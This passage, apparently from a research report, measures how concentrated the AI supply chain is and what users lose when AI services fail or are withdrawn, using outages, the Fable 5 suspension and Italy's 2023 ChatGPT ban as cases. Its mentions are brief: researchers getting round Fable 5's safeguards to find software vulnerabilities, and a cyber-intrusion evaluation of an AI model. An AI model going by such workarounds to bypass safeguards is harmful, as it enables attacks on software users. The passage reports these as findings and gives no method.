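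Real providers rarely run on only one cloud. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* reports that Anthropic spreads its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. In the example, if the largest provider split its work evenly between the shared cloud and the 20% provider's cloud, the clouds' shares would be 50%, 40% and 10%, and the HHI would drop to 4,200. But if that provider's login system ran only in the shared cloud, a failure there would still lock out 70% of users. An analyst therefore has to ask providers which components have no duplicate elsewhere, and providers seldom publish this.

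### Market shares of AI models

Different measures of market share rank the AI companies in completely different orders. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* gives both revenue and users for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic took 31.4% of revenue, OpenAI 29.0% and Google 12.1%, which with the smaller firms makes an HHI of about 2,100. By monthly users, Meta leads with 1 billion, followed by OpenAI with 900 million and Google with 750 million, and the HHI is about 1,600. Anthropic has just 65 million users, or 1.6% of the total, but earns about $33 a month from each, against $2.20 at OpenAI. (Counterpoint Research's commentary puts the Anthropic figure at $16.20, but its own revenue and user numbers work out at $33.)

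Web traffic looks far more concentrated. Figures from the analytics firm Similarweb, reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, imply an HHI of about 3,700, down from about 6,100 a year earlier, as Gemini rose to 26.7% and Claude to nearly 8%. PPC Land's *ChatGPT drops to 52.7% as Claude triples its AI traffic share* gives a slightly later reading, from 26 May 2026. These figures count website visits, so they leave out phone apps and the programming interfaces (APIs) through which companies build AI into their own software.

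A third measure is the volume of text that models process, which providers count in tokens, or fragments of words. No public source covers the whole market, but OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, publishes its own traffic. In one of its tables from around the week of 19 October 2026, DeepSeek had 26.5% of requests, OpenAI 18.5% and Anthropic 5.5%, and the HHI was 1,600 to 1,700. Open-weight models processed 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that the investor Tunguz could attribute to either open or closed models. OpenRouter's customers are developers who have chosen to shop around and can switch models by changing a line of code, unlike a bank with a three-year contract.

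Revenue shares depend on which companies an analyst counts and how those companies record sales. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports that the two companies have about 89% of AI startup revenue, a total that excludes Google and Microsoft. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the pair's combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August and cites an estimate of $175 billion for all generative AI in June, which makes their share about 60%. You and Bye also note that Anthropic records the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI records only the part it receives. If a cloud company kept $30 of a $100 sale, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI $70.

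Revenue is probably the best guide to lost work, since employers tend to pay more for AI that does more. User counts are a better guide to household losses. Neither gives the right concentration figure for a firm that can't use every provider. For example, if a US company's rules exclude the five Chinese firms whose revenue shares Counterpoint Research reports, the HHI of its remaining options is about 2,600.

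A shutdown order can apply to every provider in a country at once, a kind of shared failure that engineers don't usually plan for. By Counterpoint Research's figures, US companies earn 83.5% of the revenue and Chinese companies 11.6%. Treating each country as a single firm gives an HHI of about 7,100. The American share may have grown since the quarter those figures cover. Chinese firms' revenue that quarter was 19% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives about 10% for China's six leading firms in October, though the two sources may not count the same revenue.

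### Clouds, chips and chip factories

The survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (2024) is unusual in covering several layers of the AI supply chain for the same users. It asked British financial firms to name their outside AI suppliers. The top three model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, while the top three cloud suppliers made up 73% of the cloud suppliers. A bank that looks only at its model suppliers would therefore think its AI suppliers are more varied than they are.

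Synergy Research Group put Amazon at 29% of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. These three alone contribute about 1,400 to the HHI. The figures cover all cloud computing, including ordinary websites and storage, so they are only a rough guide to where AI runs.

Some AI companies also rent computers from direct rivals. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use the entire capacity of a Memphis data center owned by SpaceXAI, which develops the chatbot Grok (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*, 2026). A second, larger Memphis site serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the code editor Cursor (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*, 2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). An order to cut power to the larger site would affect three companies that appear independent in market-share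 tables.

The market is even more concentrated further down the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's designs supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025. That share alone puts the HHI for chips at 3,600 or more. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 70% of contract chipmaking in mid-2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, which implies an HHI of at least 4,900. TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is higher, because Nvidia's main competitors also use its factories. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

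| Layer and measure | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by users, early 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | Meta, 25% | About 1,600 |
| Models, by revenue, early 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | Anthropic, 31% | About 2,100 |
| Models, by web visits, spring 2026 (The Decoder) | OpenAI, 54% | About 3,700 |
| Models, by revenue, grouped by country | United States, 84% | About 7,100 |
| Clouds, by spending, late 2025 | Amazon, 29% | At least 1,400 |
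| AI chips, by computing power, end of 2025 | Nvidia, over 60% | At least 3,600 |
| Contract chipmaking, mid-2025 | TSMC, about 70% | At least 4,900 |

It would be a mistake to pick the highest number for a single company and call it the weakest point, because the layers fail at different speeds. When a cloud region goes down, users lose service within seconds. If TSMC's factories stopped tomorrow, every chip already in a data center would keep running, and the damage would appear over months as companies failed to get new ones. Concentration among chipmakers therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of a one-day shutdown. In a long one it limits how quickly anyone could build replacement capacity. (A faulty software update from Nvidia would be an exception, since it could disable many chips at once.)

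### Providers failing together

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for part of the same morning. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. Claude's main incident ran from 6:26 to 9:16 a.m. Pacific time, according to status page entries listed in Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Grok failed at about the same time as Claude and stayed down for more than three and a half hours. ChatGPT's problems began at about 7:43 a.m.

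OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis compute center and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) includes the full statement. A shared cause seems likely for the Grok and Claude outages, since Anthropic rents computers in Memphis and Claude failed within minutes of Grok, but neither company has confirmed one. Some coverage pointed to a Microsoft data center region instead, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's incident history.

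ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, which fits a separate fault. Users on X suggested that people switching from Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. OpenAI didn't mention overload in its explanation, so this is speculation, but something similar seems to have happened before. When ChatGPT and Claude both went down in June 2024, the search service Perplexity ran out of capacity because of a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

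Cursor lets programmers choose among several companies' models, but the failures at Grok and Claude still caused an outage there, which Cursor confirmed, according to 9to5Google.

The length of the overlap depends on the definition of an outage. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that all three services were affected for 93 minutes. OpenAI says it fixed its routing error after about 34 minutes, but it recorded more errors afterward. The 34-minute figure is the safer estimate for a total loss of access, because the 93 minutes include time when some requests went through.

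Is either figure more than bad luck would produce? OpenAI reported 99.64% availability for ChatGPT over the 90 days to early September, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website. If failures were independent, both would be down together for

0.0036 × 0.006 × 129,600 minutes ≈ 2.8 minutes per quarter.

At that rate, 34 minutes of overlap would take about three years to accumulate and 93 minutes about eight, even before adding Grok. This suggests the failures were related, but the calculation covers only one morning, which drew attention because it was odd. Unrelated failures may also cluster in working hours, when heavy demand and engineers' changes to live systems are both more likely.

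The published percentages can also hide partial failures when they average over many users and components. OpenAI's page showed 100% availability for its coding tool Codex over a period that included 23 July, when OpenAI (2026) recorded nearly seven hours of elevated errors in ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and 3 September, when the company reported errors in Codex.

OpenAI traced the July incident to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, whose automatic defences against attack then set off a second wave of disruption. The provider was probably Microsoft, whose incident history has a report on its West US region for the same date. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which delivers content for about a fifth of the world's websites, took down ChatGPT and reportedly Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services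 offline* (2025). Other outages affect only one company's customers, as when OpenAI released a configuration change that didn't match a service already in use. Analysts who want to estimate how often providers fail together should therefore sort past incidents by cause before counting them. Insurers do something similar when they look for single points of failure.

### What user complaints can measure

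Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working, provides a record of disruptions that doesn't depend on the providers. Ookla, which owns it, analysed 471 days of US reports, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted "high-signal disruption days", on which a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, these rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the fourth, and to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

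The eightfold increase overstates any decline in reliability, because Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days and its threshold was based on a period when it had far fewer users. Claude had almost no reports until the middle of July 2025, so roughly 195 of the 471 days used to calculate its median were close to zero. The median therefore falls among its quietest days after July, when it still had far fewer users than in 2026. If, for illustration, Claude drew 20 reports on its median day and its users then multiplied by eight, an ordinary day would bring 160 reports, and a slightly worse day would pass the threshold of 200. The other three apps had 12 disruption days between them in early 2026, against at most 6 a year earlier, which is still a real increase but a much smaller one. ChatGPT had only two, and its median was lower in April 2026 than in April 2025.

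A rolling median, or reports per user, would fix most of this problem. The count also adds up service-days, so a morning when three apps fail counts three times. The published totals don't show how many of the 51 fell on the same day, but Ookla's data could. Claude was over the threshold on 39 of 90 days and Gemini on 7, so by chance both would be over it on about three days (39 × 7 ÷ 90). If all seven of Gemini's bad days were also bad days for Claude, they would probably have a common cause.

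Complaints can't measure economic loss. On 3 September, Notebookcheck counted peaks of more than 35,000 reports for ChatGPT, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok. Grok was down the longest but had the fewest reports of the three. ChatGPT drew 25 times as many reports as Claude, although Anthropic's revenue was slightly larger than OpenAI's earlier in the year. Many of Claude's customers are businesses, where one engineer may notice a fault that holds up a thousand people, and software agents that stop working don't file complaints. People also blame the wrong service. Gemini drew around 500 reports that day even though Google declared no outage. Some may have come from real slowdowns and some from confused users.

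Complaints can help establish when a failure began. On 3 September, for example, they spiked before the official notices appeared.

### Measuring fallback

The easiest fallback to count is a second provider. US users in a Stanford survey use 2.6 AI products on average, but that could mean half use about four and the other half use only one, with no second product to fall back on. Two products may also run on the same model. Microsoft's Copilot relies heavily on OpenAI's models, so someone who uses both Copilot and ChatGPT depends, for many purposes, on one provider. It would be more useful to ask users which product they would switch to if their main one stopped, and whether they have used it for the same task in the past month.

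For firms, the most informative measure is how long a switch takes in practice. Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model from a workflow and checking whether staff can finish the same task without requesting new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for engineers. If switching takes time *t*, the shutdown lasts for time *T*, and the fallback then delivers a fraction *q* of the normal value, the share of the gross loss that it saves is

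f = q(1 − t/T), before the cost of the fallback itself.

In an illustrative case, a firm's second provider is 80% as good as its first. If switching takes four hours, the firm saves 40% of the loss in an eight-hour shutdown and 78% in one lasting a working month (168 hours). Rehearsing until switching takes fifteen minutes raises those figures to 78% and 80%. Rehearsal therefore nearly doubles the protection against a short shutdown but adds little in a long one, where the quality and capacity of the alternative matter much more. Users' response to the disappearance of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a separate and better test, because nobody had scheduled it.

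Open-weight models offer more independence, because no provider can withdraw a copy that a firm already holds. Their quality depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the break-in once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. This puts *q* at about 0.6 when measured by steps and about 0.15 when measured by completed break-ins. Hacking is an unusual task, but the same gap could appear in any long piece of work that has no value until it is complete.

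Running such a model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. A firm would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load one copy, and more memory to run it. Much smaller models run on a laptop or a phone, and Notebookcheck suggests keeping one for emergencies but concedes that it won't match the large cloud models. A firm can estimate how many servers it needs by dividing the tokens per second it uses at its busiest by the number one server can produce. For example, a firm that uses 50,000 tokens per second would need ten servers that produce 5,000 each. It should count only servers it owns or has firmly reserved, because in a wide shutdown everyone else would be trying to rent servers too. The large share of open-weight models on OpenRouter doesn't show that firms have this capacity,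 since those models mostly run in the cloud.

The table shows which fallbacks would survive four kinds of failure, assuming the firm's current and second providers are both American.

| Fallback | One provider stops | The provider's cloud fails | US order halts all frontier models | All machine learning stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider on the same cloud | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
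| Second provider on another cloud | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Open-weight model on another cloud | Works | Works | Depends on the order | Fails |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own servers | Works | Works | Probably works | Fails |
| Older software and trained staff | Works | Works | Works | Works, if neither relies on machine learning |

Financial regulators have started to collect this kind of information. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across the G20 countries, discussed possible indicators in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The indicators for AI bought from outside suppliers cover how critical the service is, how concentrated its suppliers are and how easily firms could switch to another. The Board found that most authorities were at an early stage, with inconsistent definitions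 and little comparable data. Ease of switching is the hardest of the three to learn from a questionnaire. A bank can list its suppliers from its invoices, but it won't know whether it can replace one until it tries. Regulators would learn more by asking when a bank last tested a replacement, and with what result, than by asking whether it has a plan.

Manual procedures need the same kind of practical testing. A one-day drill without AI quickly reveals problems such as faded skills, an expired licence for the old software, or instructions that refer to a screen that no longer exists. The availability of outside labour should be doubted as much as that of rented servers. If every insurer plans to call back the same retired specialists, most insurers won't get them.

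### Evidence on skill loss

Even if staff are available to take over from AI, they may work less well than they did before it arrived. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations performed without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced a tool that highlights possible growths. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

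That is a fall of about a fifth within months, among experienced doctors. If AI caused the fall, a shutdown would leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. However, the researchers didn't assign patients at random. Once a clinic has AI, the patients it examines without it may differ from the rest, which could explain part of the drop of six percentage points. A trial that randomly withdrew the AI on some days would resolve much of this uncertainty.

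Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse than those students in a later exam where nobody had a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The students were still learning, so the experiment provides little evidence about surveyors with twenty years' experience, but it is a warning about their trainees. A firm could pass every drill this year and still lose its human fallback as its experts retire, if their trainees haven't learned to work without AI.

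Aviation has a longer history with automation, which has damaged some skills more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator as the automatic systems were progressively switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised it. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. If office work follows the same pattern, an insurer's staff will still be able to fill in the settlement form by hand, but the skill most likely to have faded is noticing that the claim is wrong. A drill that checks only whether they complete the form will not test that skill.

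## What happened when AI services were withdrawn

A few times since 2023, a government or a technical fault has cut off an AI service, and researchers have used public records to measure how much less its users did. Unlike staff in a drill, whose managers choose the day and prepare for it, these users had made no plans for the loss. These cases are the closest thing to a direct measurement of reliance, although users still had some other AI available in every case.

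### Comparing people who lost access with people who kept it

When an outside decision unrelated to developers' work takes away an AI model, its value can be estimated by comparing the same people on the same projects before and after. Comparing users with non-users is less reliable because early adopters may be more skilled or busier. Comparing one developer's results with two models can also mislead, because people tend to give the hardest jobs to the strongest model, which makes it look slow and unreliable.

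Work also rises and falls for other reasons, so a plain comparison of before and after can mislead. Economists handle this with a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among people who kept access from the change among people who lost it:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Here *A* is the average output of the people who lost access, *B* is the average output of the people who kept it, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the withdrawal. Suppose the people who lost access go from 10 finished tasks a week to 8, while the others go from 10 to 9 because of a public holiday. The withdrawal and the holiday each reduced the first group's output by one task a week.

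The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had lost access. Researchers can't observe that, but they can run a placebo test, which applies the same calculation to a period when access didn't change. If the result is far from zero, the groups were changing by different amounts even without a withdrawal.

The subtraction also removes any harm that both groups suffer, which is a problem for estimating the cost of a shutdown. Users who lose a model may switch to its nearest substitute and slow it down for the people already using it. Suppose the withdrawal reduces output by 3% among people who lost access and, through congestion, by 2% among those who kept it. The estimated loss would be 1%, and if the people who kept access are thirty times as numerous, that estimate would leave out nearly all of the damage. If all AI in a country were shut down, nobody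 there would keep access, so researchers would have to make the comparison with another country or with people who never used AI.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

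Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as an export control that barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a source in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A cost estimate based on the order's wording would therefore have left out every American user.

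Anthropic disputed the need for the order and said that weaker, freely available models could find the same vulnerabilities. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running throughout. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension to test whether a model with better benchmark scores helps developers finish more work. Claude Code's signature on a commit can name the model involved, and some developers' pull requests repeat it in their descriptions. Hua found 297 developers whose public pull requests named Fable 5 during its three days on sale. The control group was 8,908 developers whose pull requests named Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests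 that developers merged within seven days. Hua fitted the equation

Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + ε

to every pull request. *Y* is 1 if someone merged the pull request within seven days and 0 if not. The term *α* differs for each developer and absorbs lasting differences between people, *γ* differs for each day and absorbs whatever affected everyone that day, and *ε* is the remaining error. *P₀*, *P₁* and *P₃* equal 1 for the Fable 5 users' pull requests from before the release, from the three days on sale and from the two weeks after access returned. The suspension is the baseline, so the effect of having access is the average of *β₁* and *β₃*. Because this design uses both the loss and the return, some other event could fake the result only if it affected Fable 5 users alone, began around 12 June and ended around 1 July.

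Users switched quickly. The share of their pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, and during the suspension 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from −1.4 to +4.3. These developers merged about 92% of their pull requests during the suspension, so if the number of pull requests stayed the same, losing Fable 5 reduced their merged work by about 1.5%, and probably by no more than 4.5%. They also didn't obviously slow down, opening 4.8 pull requests each per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

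Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), so there was no sign that a newer model gets more work merged. This estimate is more precise, but it is weaker evidence of cause because developers chose when to upgrade.

### What Hua's result says about reliance

Until three days before the suspension, these developers would have considered Opus 4.8 Anthropic's best model. It scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, against 80.0% for Fable 5. When they lost Fable 5, they went back to the tool they had used the week before. Three days was also too short for anyone to dismiss a colleague, forget a skill or redesign a product around the new model. The study therefore measures what the best model adds to the next best, and provides little evidence of what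 AI adds to having none. The 32% fall in pull requests implied by He and colleagues' results is roughly twenty times the loss implied by Hua's estimate, but this ratio is only a rough guide because the two studies count different things at different places.

The merge rate is also an insensitive measure. Fable 5 users already merged 92.7% of their pull requests before the release, so a better model could raise the rate by only about seven percentage points. A merge also mostly shows that the pull request's author was satisfied. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical author merged within half an hour.

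A more serious problem for a shutdown estimate is that the merge rate measures only the share of pull requests that are merged. A developer who lost all AI and finished half as much work could still have a merge rate of 100%. The number of pull requests should show the drop, but Hua had no reliable comparison for it, because the control group's count fell from 6.5 a day to 3.4 for reasons related to how Hua sampled the group. The data also don't record hours worked. If a developer spent an extra evening correcting Opus 4.8's work before opening a pull request, both the count and the merge rate would look normal.

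Hua's placebo test compared the weeks before the release with the suspension, two periods when nobody had Fable 5. It gave a difference of −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate is nearly twice the size of the effect the study was trying to detect. The suspension analysis can therefore rule out a large loss in merge rate but can't distinguish a small loss from none. One of its many alternative versions, which included all of these developers' pull requests and gave every developer equal weight, produced a statistically significant effect of 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). The main version gives every pull request equal weight, so the busiest developers dominate the result. With this many versions, one significant result could easily be chance, but a typical user may have lost somewhat more than the headline figure suggests.

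Developers also used Fable 5 for only part of their work when they had access to it. Its share of pull requests was about 54 percentage points higher, on average, over the two periods of access than during the suspension. Dividing the effect by 0.54 gives about 2.7 points for each pull request that used the model, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

The study doesn't measure some of the most likely losses. Hua left out the first weekend of the suspension because pull requests opened just after a switch may contain code from before it. That makes sense when comparing two models, but it excludes the hours when people found and repaired failed jobs. The daily terms in the equation also remove any slowdown in Opus 4.8 as Fable 5 users arrived. In the fallback formula f = q(1 − t/T), the study estimates *q*, the quality of the fallback once users have settled in, at about 0.985 for this kind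 of work, but it doesn't measure *t*, the time they needed to switch.

After access returned, only 26.9% of the users' pull requests named Fable 5. This looks like evidence that they hardly missed it, but the figure has several other explanations:

- Until 7 July, subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to use credits.
- Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which stopped more harmless coding requests than before and passed them to Opus 4.8.
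- A new model, Claude Sonnet 5, had come out on 30 June, and the 4 July holiday fell in the same fortnight.
- A further 33.7% of the pull requests credited Claude without naming a model, and most of those came from one developer's custom footer. Among pull requests that did name a model, Fable 5's share was about 41%.

Hua attributes the small effect to developers mostly handing agents tasks that the older model could already do. Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half of whom said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Developers' pull requests also showed no sign of harder tasks after the upgrades. If this is right, reliance on a new model starts near zero at release and grows as people learn to give it work that its predecessor would fail. A suspension a year after release could then cost much more than one after three days, even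 with the same substitute available.

### Businesses stopped in the middle of a task

The author Gene Kim had a more painful experience in the same weeks, according to an account by the publisher O'Reilly. He was testing whether a project built with Fable 5 could continue without it. Fable 5 would rewrite the documentation and prepare answer keys, and then a fresh session of Opus 4.8, given only the code and the documents, would have to pass a set of tests. About one day into the ten-day plan, Fable 5 became unavailable and Opus 4.8 took over in mid-conversation. Kim declared an incident of the highest severity and shut down five timers.

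Sean McDonnell, a British founder, also lost Fable 5 partway through a project but had a backup plan, according to a summary on the news site Feedbagel. In NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, the head of the Indian security company Indusface said that teams lost access overnight and that "a single foreign government's decision had become their outage". The executives in that article gave no figures for their losses, and several run companies that sell security or IT services, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

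These accounts are consistent with Hua's estimate, because journalists look for people who were badly affected, whereas Hua averages over everyone. Suppose one user in twenty lost two working days and the rest lost nothing. Over the 12 weekdays from 15 to 30 June, the average loss would be 0.8%, well inside Hua's interval. Kim's trouble also came mostly from having to restart work, which a merge rate wouldn't show. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the research firm Gartner judged that the immediate impact was limited because the models had been on sale for only three days. It warned, however, that where a process depended on the strongest model, people might have to take the work back, because no weaker model could do it.

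Mythos 5 is the most likely place to find such processes, and Hua's study doesn't cover it. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter to the administration complaining that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so its users had no equal substitute. Their loss would be the flaws that they found weeks late or that an attacker found first. This added risk may cause no visible damage for months, or ever, so an estimate based on lost output will miss it.

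### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

The first natural experiment of this kind began on 1 April 2023, when the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, then four months old, over privacy concerns. The authority lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI addressed those concerns. Two economists published an analysis within three weeks of the ban and replaced it a year later with a larger one that reached a different conclusion.

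The first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria and France, over 8,000 people in all. The main outcome was whether a user published a software release on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by about 50% on the first two business days of the ban. The difference disappeared over the next three business days. Users without an affiliation showed no effect.

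The result is fragile. Affiliated users published a release on only about 2.4% of days, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5. The 95% interval for the fall therefore runs from about 9% to about 91% of the normal rate. The paper tested four outcomes in each of the two groups, and only releases among affiliated users showed a significant effect. If the ban had no effect and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). This concern is weaker because releases were the outcome the two economists preferred from the start.

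*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with those from 3 to 6 April, stopping before Easter. Across all users, the ban had no significant effect on output. The estimate was slightly positive, and its confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 4% in the chance that a user did productive work on a given day. This result supersedes the earlier estimate of a 50% fall in Italian developers' output, which measured output by releases.

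The effects differed by experience, which the two economists measured by the age of a user's GitHub account. Among people who had joined in 2017 or later, the chance of productive activity rose by almost a tenth when ChatGPT became unavailable, and more of their suggested changes were accepted into projects. Users with older accounts produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or other tasks). Across all users, the chance of closing an issue on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, roughly a third of the 1.4% base rate. The gains among newer users were the most robust result after the economists corrected for testing many outcomes at once.

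Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because its answers were often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study from the time in which ChatGPT answered 52% of programming questions incorrectly and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. An inexperienced developer could easily have wasted more time on bad code than the good code saved. Kreitmeir and Raschky also allow that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. The finding is about the models of early 2023, so it is a poor basis for any current estimate now that developers use coding agents.

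The finding that people evaded the ban has held up better. In the first version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries, a technique called synthetic control. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose significantly after the ban, and so did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The two economists suspected that releases fell briefly because people spent time getting around the block. Many employers forbid these tools on work devices, so evasion was probably easier at home than in the office.

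Italians could use VPNs to evade the ban because OpenAI was still running ChatGPT everywhere else. A VPN could not have restored access to Fable 5, since Anthropic had stopped serving it to customers in every country. An estimate should therefore distinguish blocking access to a system from switching it off at the source. A block costs less because people can evade it, and for the same reason it offers less protection if the system is dangerous. Italians could also keep using AI for code without evading the ban, because GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

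In *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, Quispe and Grijalba (2024) compared countries that got ChatGPT at its launch with countries that didn't. They found that software activity per person rose significantly more where people had access. This difference is weak evidence of what a ban would cost, partly because the data end in March 2023 and cover only four months of ChatGPT. The countries without access also included Russia and China, where a war and the end of pandemic lockdowns affected work during the same period. Even a sound estimate would measure the gain from getting AI, which can be smaller than the loss from giving it up.

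### Outages and the federal phase-out

Outages happen far more often than bans, so they give researchers many small experiments to study. An outage usually affects every user of a service at once, so researchers have to compare the hours when the service was down with similar hours when it was up. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) made this comparison and found that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had just released news. This is consistent with some investors using ChatGPT to digest the news before they traded.

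The result is good evidence of use and shows that some users have no instant fallback, but it is much weaker evidence of loss. An investor who waits two hours and then places the same order has lost little, and a drop in trading volume is not a drop in output. To measure reliance, a study would also have to check whether volume rose above normal once the service returned, which would indicate that delayed trades were made later (recapture).

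Outage studies have their own bias because heavy demand can cause outages. If services fail most often on busy days, comparing work during an outage with work on an average day will underestimate the loss. Researchers can reduce this bias by using only failures with an outside cause, such as a broken network at a supplier. The morning of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed, would be especially useful because the obvious substitutes were unavailable too. Public code repositories record the time of every commit, so a study could compare the hourly output of developers whose commits normally credit Claude with that of developers who use no AI. However, the complete failure lasted only about half an hour, so the study would show only how people handle a very short interruption.

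In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which required the military to stop using its models and barred defence contractors from using them on government contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

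Unlike the others, this withdrawal has no fixed end, so it could show whether losses fade as users adapt. The costs would mostly come from switching, which requires new contracts, security approvals, rebuilt software and retraining. Kahn does not estimate them. A researcher could compare agencies that depended on Claude with agencies that already used a rival, tracking a measure common to both, such as the time taken to process an application. Since every rival remained available, even a careful study would measure only the cost of losing one supplier.

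### The shutdowns nobody has observed

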